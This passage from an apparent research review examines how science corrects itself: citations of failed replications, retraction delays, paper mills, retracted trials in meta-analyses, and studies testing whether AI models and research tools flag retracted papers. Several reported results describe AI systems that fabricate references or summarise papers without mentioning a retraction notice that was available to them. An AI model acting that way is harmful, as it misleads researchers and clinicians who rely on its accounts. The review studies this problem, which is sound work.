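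Serra-Garcia and Gneezy studied 80 papers from the 2015 project and the two that Camerer led. Papers that failed to replicate had 153 more citations on average than papers that succeeded, and the yearly gap of about 16 citations did not close after the failures became public. They read roughly 2,000 later citations of the failed papers, and only 12% acknowledged the failure. This is more than von Hippel's 3%, partly because they also counted mentions of failures reported elsewhere. Experts betting on the replications had predicted many of the failures, so Serra-Garcia and Gneezy think reviewers may apply lower standards to interesting results. They could not test this explanation, but if it is right, the findings that most need correction also spread the most widely.

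*Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (Clark, Connor and Isch, 2023), a larger study, is more encouraging. It followed 228 papers that had failed to replicate and compared their citations with what earlier trends predicted. Citations fell by 14% on average, from about 24 a year to 21, and the decline grew with time. This doesn't necessarily conflict with von Hippel's estimate, because a study of 98 articles could easily miss a drop of that size. But Clark and colleagues had no comparison group of papers that replicated or that nobody had tested. If psychologists were losing faith in small studies generally, these papers would have lost citations anyway. *Do Replications Influence the Impact of Original Claims?* (Wallrich and Röseler, 2026) addresses this problem by matching failed studies with controls, drawing on a library of more than 1,000 replications.

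Even if the 14% estimate is right, the drop is small and comes late. According to figures in the Good Science Project's *Back and Forth on the Value of Replication*, the average paper receives almost half of its lifetime citations by its sixth year. The 2015 project tested papers from 2008, so a 14% drop in the remaining half would have cut the lifetime total by about 7%.

Researchers may ignore a failed replication or may never have heard of it, and the remedy depends on which is more common. FORRT's *Making Replications Count* offers tools that display known replications beside a paper in search results and reference managers. The project has also planned a randomised trial in which some preprint authors will receive a notice about replications of studies they cite. If the notices change what authors write, not knowing about the replications was a large part of the problem.

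### A fast correction and a slow one

Researchers do sometimes change their minds quickly when a finding fails. In July 2023, a South Korean team posted two preprints claiming that LK-99, a compound of lead, copper, phosphorus and oxygen, conducts electricity without resistance at room temperature and normal pressure. Such a material would be very valuable, and the recipe needed a furnace and common ingredients, so laboratories around the world tried it within days. Some also saw samples partly levitate over a magnet or abruptly lose most of their resistance.

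By mid-August, researchers had traced LK-99's drop in resistance to copper sulphide, an impurity whose structure changes at about 104 °C, and its partial levitation to ordinary magnetism. A group at a Max Planck institute in Stuttgart grew pure crystals of LK-99 and found they were insulators. The original team kept defending its claim of superconductivity, but within four weeks of the announcement hardly anyone else relied on it.

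Ego depletion is the idea that self-control draws on a limited resource, so using it on one task leaves less for the next. In 1998, Roy Baumeister and colleagues reported that people who had made themselves eat radishes instead of chocolate gave up sooner on a puzzle. The study had 67 participants and found an effect of about two standard deviations. In 2016, 23 laboratories tested the idea on 2,141 people and found an effect of 0.04 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero.

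*Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result* (Hardwicke, Szűcs and colleagues, 2021) examined how citations changed after replications failed. The 1998 paper received 191 citations in 2015 and 199 in 2019. In the study's sample, 79% of citations were favourable before the replication and 77% after it, and only about one citing article in five mentioned the replication. Citations changed slightly more after the failure of another well-known claim, that cartoons seem funnier to people who are made to smile by holding a pen in their teeth. Favourable citations of that study fell from 88% to 78%.

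Defenders of ego depletion can fairly point out that the 23 laboratories used a computer task adapted from a 2014 study, not the radishes and puzzle of the 1998 paper. But of the 24 sampled articles that cited the replication and still cited the 1998 paper favourably, 11 gave no reason. The 2014 study has only a few dozen citations, but more than 88% of the articles citing it also cited the replication. Specialists seem to have known about the failure, while the much larger audience for the 1998 paper either didn't know or didn't mention it.

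The effort of testing explains part of the contrast with LK-99. One laboratory could test the compound in a few days, whereas a convincing test of ego depletion took 23 laboratories. Attention explains less, because both claims were famous. But ego depletion had been gaining fame for 18 years, and by 2016 many researchers had published work that assumed it was true. Researchers refuted the LK-99 claim three weeks after it appeared, before anyone had built a career on it.

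Von Hippel's *When Does Science Self-Correct?* emphasises that correction depends partly on whether other people need the result to work. In 1900, the eminent chemist Wilhelm Ostwald offered the company BASF a process for making ammonia from the nitrogen in air. A junior chemist at BASF, Carl Bosch, tested it and got a few drops of ammonia, then nothing. He discovered that the nitrogen was coming from a contaminant in the iron catalyst. Ostwald was insulting about the finding, but BASF needed a process that worked, and Ostwald withdrew the patent application.

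Von Hippel's other reason is that chemists control the conditions of an experiment closely. If two chemists use the same temperature, pressure and catalyst and get different results, one of them has made a mistake. A psychologist can always suggest that some unnoticed feature of the setting made the difference, as 45 of the 58 counterarguments collected by Hardwicke and colleagues did. Bosch and the LK-99 researchers failed to get the effect and also found out what had misled the original researchers. Nobody has done the same for the radish experiment, so its defenders can still hope that the effect will return under the right conditions.

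Practical importance alone doesn't ensure that a finding gets checked. Fritz Haber solved the ammonia problem nine years after Ostwald's claim. After the First World War, Haber spent years developing ways to extract gold from seawater, relying on an estimate in an 1878 article. He learned only in 1923, aboard a ship that backers had fitted out with a laboratory, that the concentration was more than 10,000 times lower. People had relied on the estimate for decades, but nobody had needed it badly enough to check it. Medical research also has obvious practical uses, yet *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)* found eligible replications for only 24 of 89 highly cited studies. Clinical trials are expensive, and when a treatment fails in one patient, the doctor can't tell whether the original trial was wrong.

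### Whether reform has raised replicability

Psychologists responded to the crisis with larger samples, open data and preregistration, which means publishing the hypothesis and the planned analysis before collecting data. The Center for Open Science cites surveys showing a dramatic rise in preregistration and in data and code sharing. Preregistration meets Peirce's demand that researchers decide what they are testing before they look at the data, so there is good reason to expect it to help, but there is much less evidence that more findings now replicate.

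SCORE showed no significant change in replicability by year of publication, but the papers it covered end in 2018, before many of the reforms had spread. Some indirect evidence suggests improvement. In a 2025 analysis of about 240,000 psychology papers, Paul Bogdan found that barely significant results, which tend to replicate poorly, had become less common. The decline could reflect sounder studies, or authors who have learned which numbers look suspicious.

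*Nature Human Behaviour* published the most direct evidence in 2023 and retracted it in September 2024. In the paper, John Protzko and colleagues reported that four laboratories had used rigorous practices, including large samples and preregistration, to discover 16 new effects, and that 86% of attempts to replicate them had succeeded. Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer objected that the team had not preregistered the analysis behind this main claim, despite stating in the paper that it had. The project had originally set out to study whether effects shrink when researchers test them repeatedly. The team maintained that its mistakes were honest.

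The retraction doesn't show that rigorous practices fail, since the laboratories did run the replications and the high success rate may be genuine. But the study had no comparison group that worked without these practices, so it could not have shown that they caused the success. The case is also a discouraging example of how people who believe in rules can still fail to follow them. Readers saw the word "preregistered", and critics had to open the records to find out what the registration covered.

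*What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) describes how 67 teams tried to reproduce the results of 64 articles that the journal *Psychological Science* published in 2024 and 2025. Teams could fully reproduce 58% of the articles when they started from the final dataset, but only 28% when they started from the raw data. Much of the difficulty arose in the steps between the two, when researchers clean the data, exclude participants and construct variables. Those steps can create a false finding, and an outsider who receives only the final dataset can't inspect them.

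Incentives are changing more slowly than disclosure. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) plans to award grants for replications and to start a journal for them, according to The New York Times. Jeremy Berg, who once directed one of the NIH's institutes, told the newspaper that universities would not value replications in hiring and promotion just because researchers had chances to publish them. If Berg is right, replication will continue to depend on special projects such as SCORE.

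### Applying the method to AI-generated findings

The original papers in these projects date from before AI systems could run whole studies, so none of the success rates applies to AI-generated findings. The method would still work, because a test on new data is the same whoever wrote the original paper. It would also approximately measure how often a particular process gets things right, which is what matters in process reliabilism. A team could draw 200 papers at random from the output of one AI pipeline, replicate them and publish the success rate. Because the same software produced all the pipeline's papers, that rate might be a better guide to the rest of them than SCORE's rate is to any given psychologist's work.

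However, researchers would need to replicate almost 400 findings from each of two AI pipelines to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between replication rates of 60% and 50%. SCORE completed replications of 164 papers, and its main publications came seven years after it started. In that time, the developers of an AI pipeline would have replaced its models several times.

AI could do some of this work. In *As AI Lowers the Cost of Research, Adjudication and Attention Will Become the Bottlenecks*, Briggs distinguishes checks that only process existing information from replication, which requires collecting new data from the world. Checks of the first kind will soon take little effort, but Briggs expects replication to fall behind, so that the stock of cited but unreplicated claims grows. Briggs also observes that a paper used to be evidence that its author thought the question worth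 months of work, and readers can infer much less from a paper that took almost no effort to produce.

Some claims are an exception because researchers can test them on data that someone else keeps collecting, such as each new wave of a national survey. An AI system could retest these claims automatically. In SCORE, replications succeeded for 51% of papers when they used existing but independent data and 48% when they used newly collected data, which suggests that such tests are worth running. Experiments that run entirely on computers are also cheap to repeat with fresh data. To repeat an experiment on liver cells, someone still has to grow the cultures. A second laboratory would also have to score the images without the original AI model, or it would repeat any mistake the model makes about scarring.

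## Retraction records: how slowly corrections arrive and how little they spread

When a finding fails to replicate, the journal usually leaves the original paper unchanged, and readers have to learn of the failure elsewhere. A retraction should be harder to miss because the journal itself issues it. Databases also record the date of each retraction, so researchers can measure how long it took and count the authors who kept citing the paper afterwards.

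### From complaint to notice

A retraction often begins when a reader notices a problem, such as the same image appearing in two supposedly different experiments. The reader writes to the editor or comments on PubPeer, a website for discussing published papers. The editor asks the authors to explain and may ask their university to investigate. Guidelines from the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), summarised in STAT's *Mistakes Happen in Research But Corrections Often Don't* (2023), recommend a correction when only a small part of the paper is unsound and a retraction when the flaws might affect its findings. Journals can also publish an expression of concern to warn readers during the inquiry. STAT found little consensus on how the process should work beyond this.

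An inquiry into a published paper can take years. *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the median time from a complaint to the journal's first correction is 22.1 months. Journals don't usually disclose when they learned of a problem, so broader figures are lacking, according to *NASEM敦促学术期刊更快纠正错误* by the Chinese science journalist 文 (2026). COPE asks journals to respond promptly but sets no deadline.

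In November 2026, a committee of the US National Academies proposed a timetable in *Corrections and Retractions*. Editors would have 4 weeks to assess a complaint. By week 12 they should have published at least an interim notice or be deciding the case, and by week 25 they should have resolved most cases. The 22.1-month estimate is nearly four times as long as 25 weeks. The committee also wants editors to judge a paper's reliability separately from any university misconduct investigation. Such an investigation has to establish intent and blame, but an editor can recognize an impossible figure without knowing who made it.

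Authors seldom initiate retractions. Xu and colleagues studied 1,330 retracted clinical trials and found that journals initiated 85% of the retractions and authors 9%. In *Artificial intelligence in the retraction spotlight*, Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan (2026) examined 335 retracted papers about AI and found only five that their authors alone had asked to withdraw. Among the author teams whose views were recorded, 34 disagreed with the retraction, 15 agreed and 4 agreed in part.

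Shame is a likely reason that corrections arrive slowly. Mo, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*, cite an analysis that attributed 67% of retractions to misconduct and 21% to honest mistakes. An author who withdraws a paper over a coding error therefore joins a list made up mostly of misconduct cases. The National Academies committee hopes to change this by making correction a routine part of research, though many people have called for the same change before.

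The committee's own report needed a correction before most people could read it. According to the National Academies' *Statement on Publication of New Report* (2026), some references gave the wrong first names for authors because staff had added references during revision without a final check. The National Academies postponed the release from 19 to 24 November and checked every citation. These errors were easier to correct than most disputed results, because nobody's career depended on them and the publisher could fix them without anyone else's agreement.

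### Counts and delays

Journalists, not publishers, built the best-known list of retractions. Retraction Watch, a news site founded in 2010, reports on retractions and maintains a database of them. Fahy (2026), in *Watchdog Science Journalism*, describes the site as a hybrid of journalism and scientific infrastructure. The database held more than 43,000 retractions in September 2023 (Retraction Watch, *Weekend reads*, 2023) and more than 63,000 in January 2026 (Retraction Watch, 2026). It grew by roughly 9,000 a year, though some additions may be older retractions.

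Retracted papers are a small but growing share of the literature. Journals have retracted about 0.2% of the articles published in 2022, three times the rate of a decade earlier, according to infoDOCKET's *Why retractions data could be a powerful tool for cleaning up science* (2025). Mo and colleagues report that retracted papers increased by about 22% a year between 2000 and 2022, while total publications increased by about 6%.

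One paper, citing the Retraction Watch database, reports that retractions typically come about 2.4 years after publication. The delay varies widely. For the 1,330 retracted clinical trials, the median was 21.3 months, but a quarter took more than seven years. For the 335 retracted papers about AI, the median was 550 days.

These figures probably understate the true delay, because they include only papers that journals have already retracted. A flawed 2024 paper that won't be retracted until 2040, for example, isn't counted yet. In *Retractions Occurring More Quickly* (2013), Palmer reported that the average delay had fallen from about 50 months before 2002 to about 24 months since. But the researchers behind that finding warned that some recent articles might have problems nobody had recognised yet.

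The retraction rate is also a poor measure of how much published research is wrong. In a study that Mo and colleagues describe, the microbiologist Elisabeth Bik and others checked more than 20,000 biomedical papers and found improperly duplicated images in about 4%. At least half of those papers suggested deliberate manipulation. The average retraction rate since 2000 is about 0.11%. Retraction Watch's founders wrote in Scientific American's *Science Corrects Itself, Right?* that journals retract only a tiny fraction of the papers they should. Journals don't generally retract a paper just because a replication failed, so most of the findings that failed to replicate in SCORE would not appear in retraction records.

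Conversely, a retracted paper may be accurate, because journals retract some papers for plagiarism or duplicate publication, and copied results can be true. Retraction counts also depend on when publishers decide to clean up. Almost half of the retractions of papers about AI came in 2023, and more than 80% of the retracted papers had appeared in special issues, where compromised peer review was a common problem. Ivan Oransky, a co-founder of Retraction Watch, said in The Scientist's *Rising retraction rates* (2026) that the rise was good because it meant "the record is being cleaned up". Whether the record is getting cleaner overall also depends on how fast new bad papers are published.

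### Paper mills

Paper mills are companies that produce fraudulent papers and sell places on the author list to researchers who need publications. The first and last places cost the most, according to *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing*, an editor-in-chief's account. People with doctorates used to write the papers, but the mills now also use AI, and they draw on open datasets to fabricate plausible results.

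*Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted* (Zhu, Jia and Leung, 2024) covers a field that paper mills have exploited heavily. MicroRNAs are short RNA molecules that help to regulate genes. Of 887 retracted papers about them, 33% were retracted for stated reasons that included a paper mill, and 88% concerned a single microRNA, usually in cancer. Most of the authors worked in Chinese hospitals. Zhu and colleagues note that doctors there had strong incentives to publish, including promotion and cash rewards.

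Richardson (2025) summarises a study, written with Luís Amaral and others, of how fast paper mills are growing. The team combined dozens of lists of articles that experts had flagged as likely paper-mill products. The number of such articles per year doubled every 1.5 years, while retracted articles doubled every three to four years and all scientific articles every 15. At those rates, suspected paper-mill output would grow sixteenfold in six years and retractions at most fourfold.

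Richardson acknowledges that the lists are biased across fields and years, and that nobody has agreed on exactly what counts as a paper mill. Some of the growth may come from people looking harder. But the number of articles with PubPeer comments also depends on people looking, and it doubled only every three to four years, so greater scrutiny probably doesn't explain all of the growth. Using a statistical model, the team estimates that there may be 100 times as many such papers as it identified, according to The New York Times (2025).

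The model of growth and correction in the theory section assumed that a community corrects a constant proportion of its remaining false papers each year. If Richardson's rates hold, that proportion is falling for paper-mill products, and nearly all of them will remain uncorrected. Fraud is a hard case for self-correction because the author already knows that the paper is false. The abstract of Richardson's study, *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing*, describes brokers who get large numbers of papers into particular journals, and strategies for evading attempts to stop them. But mass production can leave patterns, so an investigator who recognises one product of a mill may be able to find hundreds.

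### Citations after retraction

Researchers continue to cite papers after journals retract them, and they rarely mention the retraction. Hsiao and Schneider (2022), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, searched about two million open-access articles for sentences citing any of the 7,813 retracted papers in PubMed, a large index of biomedical research. They found 13,252 such sentences in articles published after the year of the retraction. Only 722 of these, or 5.4%, acknowledged the retraction. Apart from these acknowledgements, authors cited the papers much as they had before.

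Waiting until the following calendar year gave most authors a fair chance to see the notice, since medical journals take a median of 224 days to publish a submitted paper. The share of authors who knew may be somewhat higher than 5.4%, because an author can mention the retraction in one sentence and cite the paper again in another. Still, 5.4% is within the range of 3% to 12% of citing papers that mentioned a failed replication in the studies by von Hippel and by Serra-Garcia and Gneezy. Citing authors seem little more likely to learn of a formal notice from the journal than of a failed replication published elsewhere.

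Retraction seems to reduce citations. Hsiao and Schneider describe an earlier study of 250 retracted articles, 240 of which received fewer citations after retraction than in an equally long period before it. But many papers lose citations as they age, so Zhu and colleagues compared 87 retracted microRNA papers with 1,620 others from the same journals and months. They found no significant difference in citations after the retraction date and concluded that retraction was not associated with a reduction. Their data still suggest a modest effect, because the retracted papers were less likely than the others to gain more citations after that date than before it (odds ratio 0.62). Of the 478 articles that cited the retracted papers after retraction, 19 mentioned the retraction.

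Works citing Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper in *The Lancet*, by contrast, acknowledged its retractions more often over the years. The paper claimed to show an association between the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine and autism. Ten of its 13 authors retracted that interpretation in 2004, and the journal retracted the whole paper in 2010. Suelzer, Deal and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of Citations of the Retracted Article by Wakefield et al*, read 1,153 works that cite it and found that 54 of the 61 from 2018 acknowledged the retractions.

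| Retracted work | Later citations examined | Acknowledged a retraction |
|---|---|---|
| 87 microRNA papers | 478 | 4.0% |
| 7,813 papers in PubMed | 13,252 | 5.4% |
| 81 dentistry papers | 685 | 5.4% |
| 46 psychology papers | 131 | 16.0% |
| Two Covid-19 papers | 200 | 47.5% |
| Wakefield paper, 2005–2010 | 322 | 38.2% |
| Wakefield paper, 2011–2018 | 502 | 71.7% |
| Wakefield paper, 2018 only | 61 | 88.5% |

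Hsiao and Schneider collected the figures for dentistry, psychology and Covid-19 from earlier studies. For their own figure they counted sentences, so the rows are only roughly comparable, but the famous cases clearly stand out.

Fame makes a retraction more widely known, but it also changes who cites the paper. Almost 73% of the works citing Wakefield disputed or criticised the paper, and criticism was the most common attitude from the beginning. More than half of the 94 supportive citations date from before the 2004 retraction. Acknowledgement may have risen partly because supporters stopped citing the paper while critics and historians continued. The rise is therefore weak evidence that an author who wants to use an ordinary paper will learn of its retraction. Even for Wakefield, 28% of citing works from 2011 to 2018 didn't mention either retraction.

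Critical citations like these are legitimate, as are citations in research about retraction, so a raw count of citations after retraction overstates the harm. The 5.4% figure is more informative because it shows how rarely authors tell readers that anything is wrong.

### Why authors miss the notice

Many authors probably never see a retraction notice, because whether they see one depends on where they found the paper. When Suelzer and colleagues compared databases in 2019, Web of Science added "retracted article" to the title, so the warning remained when someone saved the reference. PubMed displayed a banner but did not change the title, so the saved reference showed the retraction only in a field for publication type. *The Lancet* changed the titles of its retracted papers, while *JAMA* kept the original titles but marked the web page and the PDF.

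Even careful labelling doesn't change the copies people already have. If a researcher downloaded a paper in 2015 and the journal retracted it in 2017, the researcher's PDF still has no retraction notice. An AI model trained on the original text may also lack any record of the retraction. The researcher may also cite the paper without opening it again. Zhu and colleagues found that most citations of retracted microRNA papers were in introductions and discussions, where authors often need a reference for a general statement and can easily copy one from their last paper.

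Retracted findings also spread through papers that don't cite them directly. Hsiao and Schneider describe a case in which 35 articles repeated the methods or results of a retracted paper after its retraction, and 161 later articles cited those 35. Twenty-three of the 161 relied on information from the retracted paper without citing it, so checking their reference lists for retracted papers would not have revealed the problem.

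Authors who know about a retraction don't always record it where others can find it. Of the 493 works that acknowledged one of the Wakefield retractions, 189 did so in the text but not in the reference list. The sixth edition of the American Psychological Association's style manual gave no instructions for citing a retracted paper. The American Medical Association's manual did, but common reference software didn't apply its instructions automatically.

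### From retracted trials to treatment guidelines

A medical trial can influence treatment even if doctors never read it. A systematic review collects the trials of a treatment, a meta-analysis combines their results into one estimate, and guideline committees use these estimates to advise doctors. In the VITALITY study, Xu and colleagues traced 1,330 retracted trials through this process. They found 312 of them in 847 systematic reviews, which used them in 4,095 meta-analyses. The team reproduced 3,902 of these meta-analyses from the published data and recalculated each one without the retracted trials.

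The combined effect changed direction in 8.4% of the meta-analyses and gained or lost statistical significance in 16.0%. About one in five had at least one of these changes. The effect's size changed by more than half in 15.7%. The typical meta-analysis contained only one retracted trial, about a sixth of its trials, but in 5% of the meta-analyses journals had retracted every trial, leaving no evidence.

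Removing sound trials would also have changed some of these results, because estimates from fewer trials are less stable. VITALITY did not include that comparison, but it found that removing trials retracted for problems unrelated to data changed the results about as often as removing trials with data problems. The percentages therefore show how much the reviews depended on retracted trials, but not how much those trials distorted their results.

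The most serious changes occurred in 218 meta-analyses from 68 reviews. In each, the effect reversed direction and was statistically significant before the reversal, after it, or both. Xu and colleagues found 157 guideline documents that drew on those reviews. For example, a 2006 review included eight trials, all now retracted, that compared the anti-nausea drug droperidol with a placebo to see whether it caused dizziness. A 2014 guideline on nausea after surgery used evidence from that review when it called the safety of such drugs "well established".

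Droperidol may well be safe, and the people who wrote the guideline had other data. Some guidelines also didn't use the distorted results. Removing the retracted trials reversed the same 2006 review's comparison of droperidol with another drug, granisetron, too, but the guideline didn't use that result. The 157 guidelines were therefore exposed to a problem, but some may still have given good advice. The count also leaves out guidelines in other languages and those that relied on retracted trials directly.

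Checking for retractions at the time of writing would have prevented some of this. Of the 847 reviews, 324 (38%) were published after at least one trial they included had been retracted. The other 523 were published before any of their trials were retracted, so someone would have had to go back and correct them. Mo and colleagues cite a finding that only 5% of affected systematic reviews were corrected after a retraction.

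### Better data and automatic alerts

Checking for retractions has become much easier. Crossref, a non-profit that registers identifiers for scholarly papers, acquired the Retraction Watch database in 2023 and offers it for download and automated queries. The reference manager Zotero warns users when a paper in their library has been retracted, even if they saved it before the retraction. The publisher Wiley checks the references in manuscripts against the database. Publishers have also been working through a US standards organisation on a common way to record retractions.

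There is less evidence on whether these tools change what authors cite. Hsiao and Schneider's citing articles were collected in May 2019, four years before Crossref acquired the database, so their 5.4% can serve as a baseline but can't show whether the tools work. VITALITY's searches ran until late 2024, but its 38% combines reviews from many years. Acknowledgement of the Wakefield retractions was rising before most of the tools existed.

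An alert may also work better if it explains what went wrong. Zhu and colleagues cite research on retractions from 2005 to 2014 which found that official channels were ineffective at spreading the news. Unofficial sources gave more detail about the reasons and the investigation, and they expect such detail to reduce later citations. Many notices still give very little detail. For 38% of the retracted papers about AI, the notice listed several possible faults without specifying which applied. An author who receives an alert based on such a notice can't tell whether the data are false or the journal merely mishandled the review.

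Our doctor could check in a minute whether the journal had retracted the liver paper. But the paper may depend on 40 earlier studies, and those on hundreds more. Software could check all of them, though it would find only the errors that journals have already acknowledged.

Alerts also can't correct a review already in print. Xu and colleagues needed 60 trained student volunteers to extract the data for their recalculations. If authors published the data behind each meta-analysis in machine-readable form, a program could repeat the calculation the day a journal retracted a trial. AI systems might extract the data from older reviews, with people checking a sample. The review's authors would still have to publish the new result, and if it mattered, a guideline committee would have to meet again to decide whether to change its advice.

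## Tests of whether AI models notice retracted and refuted findings

An AI system can learn of a retraction from its training data, which may include the notice or news about it, or by looking the paper up while it works. Researchers have tested both, mostly by giving AI models papers that journals had already retracted and checking whether the answers mention the retraction. Human authors set a low standard for comparison, since most of those who cite a retracted paper don't mention that it was retracted.

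### What models remember

Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, tested whether three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, could identify retracted papers from memory, without web access. The models were OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B, Google's Gemma 3 27B and DeepSeek R1 70B. Each prompt gave the title and abstract of a retracted paper and asked whether the journal had retracted it, why, and what the notice said. GPT OSS described 82% of the 161 retracted papers as not retracted, Gemma 84% and DeepSeek 88%.

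These conditions favoured the models. The papers came from the 250 with the most online attention in a list of more than 56,000 retracted or otherwise doubtful articles. Journals had retracted all 161 papers at least nine months before the models' training data ended, and the prompt asked about retraction outright. Models would presumably find it harder to recognise a retraction that produced only one short notice. But the result is weak evidence about systems that search the web, since they can find a notice without remembering it.

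For many of their wrong answers, the models gave the reason that nothing in the title or abstract indicated a retraction, as if the task were to search the text for a notice. Three papers in a comparison set turned out to have "RETRACTED:" at the start of their titles, and the models recognised these as retracted in eight of nine attempts. *Pub-Guard-LLM* (Chen, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system for predicting which biomedical papers journals will retract, reports a similar tendency. Models trained to follow instructions tended to classify every article as not retracted, which the paper attributes to a reluctance to give controversial answers. When Thelwall's models did recognise a retraction, they usually explained it wrongly. Gemma, for example, attributed the retraction of a superconductivity paper to fabricated data, but according to the official notice, the paper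 misdescribed its materials, measurements and data processing.

False alarms were very rare. Thelwall ran the same test on 34,070 other articles from eight journals and got 55 false claims of retraction from the full texts and 28 from the titles and abstracts, each out of roughly 49,000 usable answers. Nearly half of the answers about full texts were missing or in the wrong format. But few people would have had reason to connect these articles with a retraction. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a harder comparison by Konradin Metze and colleagues. They gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 references, including 50 retracted and 50 valid papers by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher with more retractions than anyone else. The chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers and wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's valid ones,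 compared with about 4.5% of papers by other people called J. Boldt. They seem to have associated retraction partly with the author, not only with particular papers.

A reader learns almost nothing when a model answers from memory that a paper is "not retracted". Journals have retracted about 1 in 500 of the papers published in 2022. If a model misses 85% of retracted papers and almost never wrongly calls a paper retracted, a "not retracted" answer lowers the chance that the paper is retracted from 1 in 500 to about 1 in 590.

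### Why asking a second model adds little

The three models Thelwall tested mostly missed the same papers. The table compares the results with those expected if each model had the same overall success rate but missed papers independently of the others.

| Models that recognised the retraction | Papers | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 14 | 0.5 |
| Two | 9 | 9 |
| One | 13 | 53 |
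| None | 125 | 98 |

GPT OSS recognised 29 retractions by itself. Adding the other two models would have raised the total to 36. If the models had missed retractions independently of one another, the total would have been about 63.

This doesn't prove that the models share a defect, because the papers also differ in how widely their retractions were reported. Suppose that a fifth of the retractions were widely reported, and that each model recognises 70% of those and 2% of the rest. Even if the models' misses are otherwise independent, all three will miss the same 122 or so of the 161 papers, while a calculation that ignores publicity will predict only 97. Those numbers are very close to Thelwall's. The models' training data probably overlap too, as Thelwall assumes, but the table can't separate the two explanations.

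The explanation makes little difference to someone hoping to use a second model as a check. It matters more for whether people and AI systems tend to miss different errors. If publicity is the main cause, the retractions that models miss are largely ones that human readers haven't heard of either, so on this task neither can do much to catch what the other misses.

### When nobody asks about retraction

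*Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* (Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues, 2025) tested whether GPT-4o mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024, would mention problems with papers without being asked about them. The model received the titles and abstracts of 217 prominent papers, most of them retracted and the rest corrected or publicly questioned, and rated each paper's quality 30 times. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction, correction or relevant error. The model gave 73% of the papers an average of at least three stars, or "internationally excellent", on the four-star scale used in Britain's national research assessment.

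The team also accidentally submitted two retraction notices in place of abstracts, which averaged 1.01 and 1.13 stars. The model could evidently respond to a notice in the prompt, but it didn't connect the other papers with notices that may have been in its training data.

The team then took 61 claims from retracted papers and asked ten times whether each was true. About two-thirds of the answers were favourable: 44% called the claim true or probably true, 10% called it consistent with research, and 13% called it partly true. Only 1% called it false. A claim in a retracted paper may still be true, though the team left out papers retracted only for duplication or ethical violations, where this is most likely. One claim, which named the earliest known species of cheetah, was certainly false because the species rests on a single forged fossil. The journal had retracted that paper in 2012.

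The model did better on some health claims. It cast doubt on five of the 61 claims every time, and three of those five were about Covid-19 and ivermectin, face masks or vaccination. Either the training data contained a lot of text refuting the Covid-19 claims or OpenAI had added safeguards for that subject. Neither would help with a retracted paper on a less widely discussed subject, such as liver fibrosis.

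A model might still avoid relying on a bad paper if it could detect the paper's errors. In a 2026 study, Thelwall asked the same three open-weight models whether published articles contained "clear errors" in their methods. Gemma reported them in at least 97% of the articles from every journal, and GPT OSS in 58% to 95%, depending on the journal. When a model reports clear errors in nearly every article, its reports can't help a reader decide which ones to discard. Thelwall also checked the claims for 30 articles and found only two plausible ones, both too complex to settle.

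### Assistants that can search

Systems that look papers up do better, though tests from 2025 and 2026 show large differences between them. In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025) took the conclusions of 93 retracted stem-cell papers and asked three chatbots which study had reached each one. ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, used retracted papers in 74 answers and pointed out the retraction in about 46 of them. Grok 3 used them in 69 answers and pointed out the retraction in 32. DeepSeek-V3 used only one retracted paper, but mostly because it invented references instead. None of the three chatbots described any of 20 valid papers as retracted.

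ChatGPT gave a warning about 62% of the time, far more often than human authors, who acknowledged a retraction in 5.4% of later citations. The comparison is loose because these questions pointed to one particular study, while an author who cites a paper in passing has less reason to discuss it.

Tools sold for research did worse at first. In June 2025, journalists asked four of them questions based on 21 retracted papers on medical imaging (*AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers*, MIT Technology Review, 2025). Elicit cited 5 of the papers, Perplexity 11, Ai2 ScholarQA 17 and Consensus 18, all without a warning. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues asked nine free tools five questions about each of 15 retracted papers (*Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, 2026). They asked for an overview of the topic and its main articles, then for a summary of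 the retracted paper, and finally whether and why the journal had retracted it. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for eight papers. Consensus, SciSpace and ScienceOS did not do so for any paper. The scoring was strict, since "heavily criticized" counted as wrong, and the data come from the summer of 2025, so newer versions may do much better.

The specialist tools probably did poorly because they search their own indexes of papers, which may lack retraction data, while a general search engine also finds news reports. In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works?*, the librarian Aaron Tay compared tools on one well-known retracted paper and one obscure one. RAG systems first find relevant documents and then write an answer from them. The deep research modes of OpenAI's and Google's assistants, which run many web searches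 before writing a report, flagged both retractions. Ai2 ScholarQA flagged only the well-known one, apparently because later papers had discussed the retraction. Undermind flagged only the obscure one, because its index happened to include "RETRACTED" in that paper's title. Two papers are too few to rank the tools, but they show how a tool can miss a retraction.

Sometimes a tool has the retraction notice but leaves it out of its answer. Tay found that Scite's search results labelled the well-known paper as retracted, but its AI assistant summarised the paper without mentioning the retraction. Results were worse with uploaded files. OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Google's NotebookLM all summarised a PDF of the obscure paper without saying it had been retracted, even when the publisher had stamped "RETRACTED" across its pages.

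### Does a database solve the problem?

A database of retractions solves much of the problem of AI tools citing retracted papers. In MIT Technology Review's first test, Consensus cited 18 of 21 retracted papers. Consensus then added retraction data from publishers, Retraction Watch and other sources, and it cited 5 of the 21 when the test was repeated in August.

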